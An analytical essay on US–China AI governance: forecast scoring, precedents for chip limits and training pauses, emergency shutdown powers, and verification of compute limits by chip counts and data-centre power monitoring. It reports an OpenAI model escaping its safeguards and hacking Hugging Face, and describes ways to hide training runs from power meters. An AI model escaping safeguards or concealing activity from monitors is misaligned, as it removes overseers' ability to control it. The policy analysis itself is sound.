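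A more specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He said at one point that the understanding covered "any military decisions" and at another that it only barred AI from launching "major" operations by itself. The broad version would apply to every drone that picks its own target, while the narrow one adds fairly little to what Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons, depending on what "major" means. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

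The low expectations were about right. Leicht was also about right when he wrote in 2025 that the United States would take little interest in international dealings on AI beyond bilateral "horse-trading". In 2026 the treasury secretary, who also negotiates tariffs for Trump, represented the United States on AI at summits that also covered coal, farm goods and rare earths. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

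### Scoring the forecasts

None of these people attached probabilities to their forecasts, so it is impossible to compute Brier scores or check calibration. The forecasts can be judged only on whether they got the direction right.

| Forecast | Date | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht: preventive governance "nearly impossible" | 2025 | No binding limits on the leading developers | Right so far |
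| Leicht: Washington will do little beyond bilateral bargaining | 2025 | Bilateral talks alongside trade | Mostly right |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: binding coordination "close to impossible" as things stand | March 2026 | None | Right so far |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: attention to AI will probably rise within 24 months | March 2026 | High on the agenda of the September summit | Right, and early |
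| Singer: no grand bargain, narrow talks possible | May 2026 | Talks in September, no bargain | Right |
| Officials: AI talks before Xi's visit | July 2026 | Held by 21 September | Right |
| Forlini's experts: no agreement to slow down | September 2026 | None | Right |
| Triolo: any agreement "a long way" off | September 2026 | Incident channel ten days later | Too low as worded |
| Leicht: Congress unlikely to act in time | September 2026 | No new law by 2 December | Right so far |
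| The Business Times' observers: no big changes at Shenzhen | November 2026 | Undefined guardrails, understanding on military AI | About right |

This apparently excellent record deserves only modest credit. The ten forecasts concern the same two governments and most come from the same eight months, so they amount to one or two independent observations. Most also predicted that nothing large would happen, and Tetlock found that the rule "always predict no change" is hard to beat.

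A few more quiet years would not settle much either. Suppose a pessimist gives a binding agreement between the United States and China a 2% chance each year and an optimist gives it 20%. After a year without one, the evidence favours the pessimist by only

0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 to 1.

At that rate, it would take more than eleven years without an agreement to favour the pessimist by ten to one, but a single agreement next year would favour the optimist by that much.

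Forecasting platforms could supply the missing numbers, but only if they worded their questions carefully. A forecast of whether governments will sign an AI treaty by 2030 combines the chance of a crisis with the chance that governments respond to one. To test the alleged bias, a platform would have to ask what governments will do within, say, 30 days of an incident that kills a stated number of people or shuts down a stated number of banks, and cancel the question if no such incident occurs.

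The pessimists were too gloomy only about steps that required little sacrifice. Discussion resumed sooner than the word "standstill" suggested, and the incident channel came quickly. They have been right so far about more demanding steps, such as limits on training or inspections by foreigners. Overall, their forecasts have been about right for ordinary times.

### Whether September 2026 was a crisis

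The pessimists' forecasts about a crisis remain untested unless September's alarm counts as a crisis. One reason to count it is that OpenAI's model got past its safeguards, and Wilkinson and colleagues list a model failure that exposes a gap between assumed and actual human control as one of three kinds of AI crisis. Another is that 21 national leaders and the European Commission called for mandatory testing that month, which would satisfy the rule that some government must ask for joint action.

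Governments rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's letter and responded with a communication channel 13 days after it. If this was a crisis, that would be evidence for pessimism about rapid AI governance in crises. The channel would hardly count as a fast response, because it is not a substantial measure and the two sides had been preparing their AI talks since at least July.

But during the September alarm, unlike in the earlier crises, nobody had died and no bank had failed, and the most frightening claims concerned the end of the decade. Leaders could dismiss a letter and a viral post in a weekend with almost no political damage, as they could not have dismissed full hospitals in Lombardy or the collapse of Lehman Brothers. September 2026 is fair evidence that warnings alone, even from the heads of the companies concerned, do not bring the two leading powers to restrain AI, but it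 is very weak evidence about what they would do after a disaster.

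## Whether the pattern carries over to compute restrictions and emergency pauses

The fourth premise is that AI governance shares the conditions that made past responses fast. In all five fast responses among the 13 crises, officials used powers they already had, and no government had to let a rival inspect its buildings. The premise may therefore hold for some AI measures and fail for others.

### Four proposals and their nearest precedents

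People who imagine governments moving quickly on AI usually have one of four measures in mind. Allies could limit sales of advanced chips, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines in 2023. One government could order companies on its territory to stop training, much as governments ordered people to stay at home in March 2020. The United States and China could jointly limit the compute used in training, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. Or most of the world could agree to pause, for which the closest precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol.

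| | Allied limits on chip sales | National order to halt training | Joint US–China limit on compute | Worldwide pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest precedent | Export controls | Lockdowns | Nuclear arms control | Ozone treaty |
| Essential actors | About five governments | One government, a few firms | Two governments, perhaps a dozen firms | Every state that could host a large data centre |
| Legal powers in force | Yes | Partial and untested | None for inspecting each other | None |
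| Who bears the cost | Chip and machine makers | The country's own AI firms | Both countries' AI firms | All developers, and states hoping to catch up |
| Gain from defecting | Rival suppliers win the sales | Foreign firms catch up | Large, possibly military | Large, and greater as more states comply |
| Can others see a breach? | Partly | Mostly, within one country | Large training runs, probably | Poorly in states that refuse inspectors |
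| Ease of reversal | Easy | Easy | Easy to quit, hard to restart | Easy to quit, hard to restart |

Allied limits on chip sales most resemble the measures that states coordinated quickly. American companies design most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and South Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies supply essential memory, materials and machines. These companies' governments already license exports. But sales limits don't affect chips a country has already installed, so they would not stop training runs already under way, though they would slow next year's.

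One government can order a halt to training, as it can order a lockdown. But a lockdown helps a country whatever its neighbours do, whereas a training halt protects it only from models trained at home. A government has good reason to act alone if the danger is that a company's own model will get past its safeguards, as OpenAI's did. If the danger is that somebody somewhere will build a model nobody can control, a government that halts alone bears all the losses from halting and still faces much of the risk.

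In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive argues that only one country can produce a model at the frontier, so the United States may be able to slow down without China's consent. That depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese companies were nine months behind and kept up their pace, they would catch up after a nine-month American halt. They would take longer if they rely on copying American models, as White House officials allege.

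Arms control is a precedent for slow coordination. American and Soviet negotiators opened the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982 and signed a treaty in July 1991. They were also limiting weapons both sides already had in excess, whereas a compute limit would stop each side from building something it fears the other will build first.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) says that whether a nuclear-style regime suits AI depends on how people develop it. He thinks such a regime could work for AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training the most advanced models fits that description today, but a finished model doesn't, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

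The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for worldwide action, but also the one people most often misapply. It phased in cuts while chemical companies developed substitutes. A pause would require developers to stop at once, and they have no substitute for training. A closer copy would cap training runs at or slightly above the size of today's largest and let members vote to tighten the cap. It would also need trade limits like the ozone treaty's, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to countries that don't join.

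### What governments can order now

The United States showed in June 2026 that it can act on AI within a day. Its order to Anthropic rested on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's own regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

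Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

The order also worked partly by accident, since Anthropic switched the models off for everyone only because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Commerce dropped the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Export powers do not obviously cover a company training a model inside the United States, although a similar order could slow training by barring the company's foreign employees from the work.

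The other American arrangement is voluntary. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not create a licensing system and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that the resulting framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download, and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

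Several politicians want stronger powers. In July, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, members of Congress from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would make the largest AI firms build a shutdown mechanism and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* examined three emergency proposals before Congress and California's government, none of which had become law by 23 November.

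Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power to a rogue AI system both quickly and lawfully, though people often assume they could. Authorities might not know where the system was running, and data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

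The European Union has clearer powers over finished models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk, and fine the company if it refuses. But the Act does not generally cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission no clear power to stop a training run. Few of the leading developers train their models in Europe anyway.

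China has built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Rules from 2023 also let regulators order a company to suspend a chatbot or similar service. These rules apply to services for the public in China, not to models still in training. But the Communist Party could probably stop a company without a specific law. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start.

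### How inspectors would check a limit

A joint limit on compute would last only if each government could verify the other's compliance. The usual proposals measure the size of a training run, because nobody can yet reliably tell which models are dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses size as a stand-in for danger and starts by excluding equipment too weak for a large run, such as personal computers.

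Inspectors would count chips by comparing production and sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips with what data centres declare. If the records showed 10 million chips and inspectors could find 9.8 million, the missing 200,000 would be only 2% of the total but could fill 20 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. The count would miss chips from any factory that withheld its records, and it would be least reliable for chips that smugglers had already moved.

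**Finding hidden data centres.** Satellite and infrared images can reveal large buildings that give off heat, and suppliers' records can show who bought the equipment for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

These methods work best against big sites. Researchers often measure sites in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that inspectors could detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledges that the figure comes from a single analysis. Developers may not need big sites for much longer. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on computers spread across continents. According to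 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), if this kind of training keeps improving, inspectors could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade.

**Monitoring declared data centres.** A data centre could secretly train a new model while lawfully running existing ones for customers. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulations to test whether a power meter could detect this rhythm. With at least two readings a second, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator had passed off as ordinary use, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

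They then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, it also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

The false-alarm rate for these longer checks was 0.1%. If the same rate applied to daily checks of 200 honest data centres, inspectors would raise about 73 false alarms a year, and each one could start a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Inspectors would need a second source of evidence, such as a record of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make this record without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to work out whether the recorded activity was allowed.

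Enforcing some rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, requires knowing what a company is doing as well as how much compute it uses. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could read internal messages, code and experiment logs, question employees and examine equipment, but could not change anything. Inspectors would learn far more than they could from a power meter, but only about companies they know of, so the plan would work only if a chip count had already ruled out large secret projects, including military ones. Research that needs little compute would be harder to find.

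### How ready the tools are

The most practical work concerns exports. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that governments could introduce in about a year to find out where chips are, who is using them and what for. They think the same checks could later help monitor an international agreement.

The tools two rivals would use to check each other are much less mature. Kimpson and colleagues worked with simulated power data. Chatham House notes that chips able to report their own location and use do not exist at scale. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what either would do after catching a violation. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do.

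AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this, because human inspectors with access to ordinary company records would be enough. That is plausible for the companies, which already log nearly everything their staff do. But governments would still have to choose inspectors, agree on what they may see and pass laws to let them in. The response to a crisis lasts weeks, so even a tool that takes a year to build would arrive too late unless governments had built it beforehand.

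### Why governments might act quickly

Optimists have good reason to point out that only a handful of firms train the most advanced models, and that these firms depend on an even smaller group of chip suppliers. A government trying to stop the largest training runs could begin by contacting a few companies, whereas stopping the spread of a virus requires changing the behaviour of millions of people. This argument is strong for the next few years, but it weakens as Chinese chipmakers improve and developers learn to train on scattered machines.

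The dangers may also threaten both powers. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Beijing probably worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about its own companies, so it has a selfish reason to want limits that bind Americans. Beijing nevertheless dismissed the American debate in September as fear-mongering. A disaster might change its view, but nobody can yet show that it would.

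Governments could also write the rules in advance. Chatham House gives the example of HFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. American-led negotiators had a full draft of an amendment to limit HFCs years before governments adopted one in Kigali in 2016. For AI, Chatham House recommends drafts with a fixed core and optional parts for different crises. It also recommends temporary national powers that take effect under predefined conditions and that courts can review. A draft saves officials writing time, but it doesn't settle who gives up what, the question that has held up the pandemic agreement for more than a year.

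David Krueger makes the most optimistic case, arguing in *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026) that the June order showed a worldwide halt could be achieved. The order is good evidence that one government can make one company switch off a model almost immediately. It is very weak evidence that a moratorium is possible, because that would need other governments to take part and would have to stop training too.

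### Why they might not

Rivalry between the United States and China is the most serious obstacle. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank replies that he was objecting to a pause without China, so he might accept one that China joined. China's state broadcaster had also published what looked like terms for talks, asking both sides to separate real security threats from ordinary competition and Washington to prove that its rules bound American companies too.

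That reply shows that the two governments could discuss a limit, but not that they could agree on one quickly, because each has asked the other to move first. AI Frontiers gives less weight to the risk of inspectors seeing trade secrets, arguing that both countries can already steal them. But a government that tolerates some spying may still refuse to admit inspectors, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse.

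Pessimists also doubt that the cause of an AI disaster would be clear. A payment system might crash because of a rogue model, a criminal using one or an ordinary fault, and governments could argue about it for months, as they did about the origins of Covid-19. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the cause can be clear, since OpenAI disclosed that its own model was responsible. But that didn't produce fast legislation. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites polling in which, by October, half of American adults said that AI development should pause. Congress had passed no new law on the subject by early December.

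Finally, no international body has the authority to direct a response. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a rate of thousands an hour. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, major governments reacted within days, but separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, the British regulator opened an investigation, French police raided the offices of the social network X, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents. The company then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

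This parallel action was fast, but it left the images available in some countries, and a dangerous model that can operate across borders would exploit the same gaps. Just Security proposes that the institutes several governments have set up to test AI should share data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. That would be a modest, achievable improvement, but it would speed up warnings, not restrictions. The lack of an institution matters less for allies, who froze Russia's reserves without any body designed for the purpose.

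### A 10% chance of a crisis

If a serious AI crisis has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and analysts put the chance of a fast joint response to it at 20%, the chance of both is 2%. If analysts have underestimated governments and the chance of a fast joint response is really 40%, the chance of both is still only 4%.

The four proposals need different estimates. States responded quickly in 38% of the 13 past crises, which is a reasonable starting point for allied limits on chip sales. None of the 13 produced a binding agreement within 30 days. That record is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21%, but the rate for a deal between rivals with mutual inspections is probably far lower. The sanctions on Russia are evidence about how allies coordinate, so they don't justify raising every estimate to 40%.

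Forecasters usually report the chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that governments act fast in one, so correcting the alleged bias changes their answer by only two percentage points. Their estimate of how likely a crisis is matters just as much. A forecaster who put that at 30%, three times as high, would report 6% with the same view of governments. The product also leaves out fast action without a crisis. If that has a 1% chance in a period with no crisis, it adds 0.9 points to the original 2%.

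Forecasters who report only the product will also struggle to discover their mistake. By the same formula that gave about 60 crises for a moderate bias, they would need about 480 independent periods to tell a true rate of 4% from a forecast of 2%. If they forecast the response separately, they would need only about 36 crises to tell a true response rate of 40% from a forecast of 20%.

Planners, such as officials who write emergency laws or draft treaties, need to know how likely a fast response is once a crisis has begun. When they choose which of two plans to prepare for the same crisis, the 10% chance of a crisis applies equally to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If a plan for allied chip limits has a 40% chance of adoption in a crisis and a plan for a worldwide pause has a 2% chance, the chip limits are 20 times as likely to be used. The pause could still be the better plan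 to prepare if it would do more than 20 times as much good.

When planners decide whether to prepare a plan, they need to estimate the chance that governments will use it. Suppose a plan costs $10 million to prepare and would be worth $1 billion if used. Its expected value is $20 million at a 2% chance of use and $40 million at 4%, so it is worth preparing either way. If it cost $30 million, it would be worth preparing only at 4%. Planners can also raise the chance of a fast response by drafting the law or testing the power meters in advance.
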